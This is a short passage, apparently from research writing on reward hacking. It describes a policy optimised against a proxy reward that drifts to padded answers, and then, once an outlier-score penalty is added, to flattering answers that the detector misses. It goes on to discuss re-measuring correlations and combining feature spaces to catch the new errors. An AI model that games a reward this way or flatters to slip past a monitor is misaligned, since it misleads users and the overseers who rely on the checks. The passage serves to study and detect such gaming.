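Without the penalty, the policy moves from ordinary answers to padded ones, which have the highest proxy reward. Outlier score and error rise together, with a correlation of 1. With the penalty, the policy moves to flattering answers instead. Gold reward is still 0, but the outlier score does not flag the error. The original run contained no flattering answers, so no analysis of it could have revealed the problem.

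The experimenter therefore has to measure the correlation again on the penalized policy's responses. If it drops sharply, the policy is probably making errors that the score doesn't detect. Scoring the same responses in the other feature spaces can show what the original score missed. If a policy penalized with reward-model features makes errors that pretrained features still detect, the two spaces detect different errors, and a combined score may work better than either alone. The experimenter would then have to optimize a policy against the combined score too, since that policy may make errors that neither space detects.
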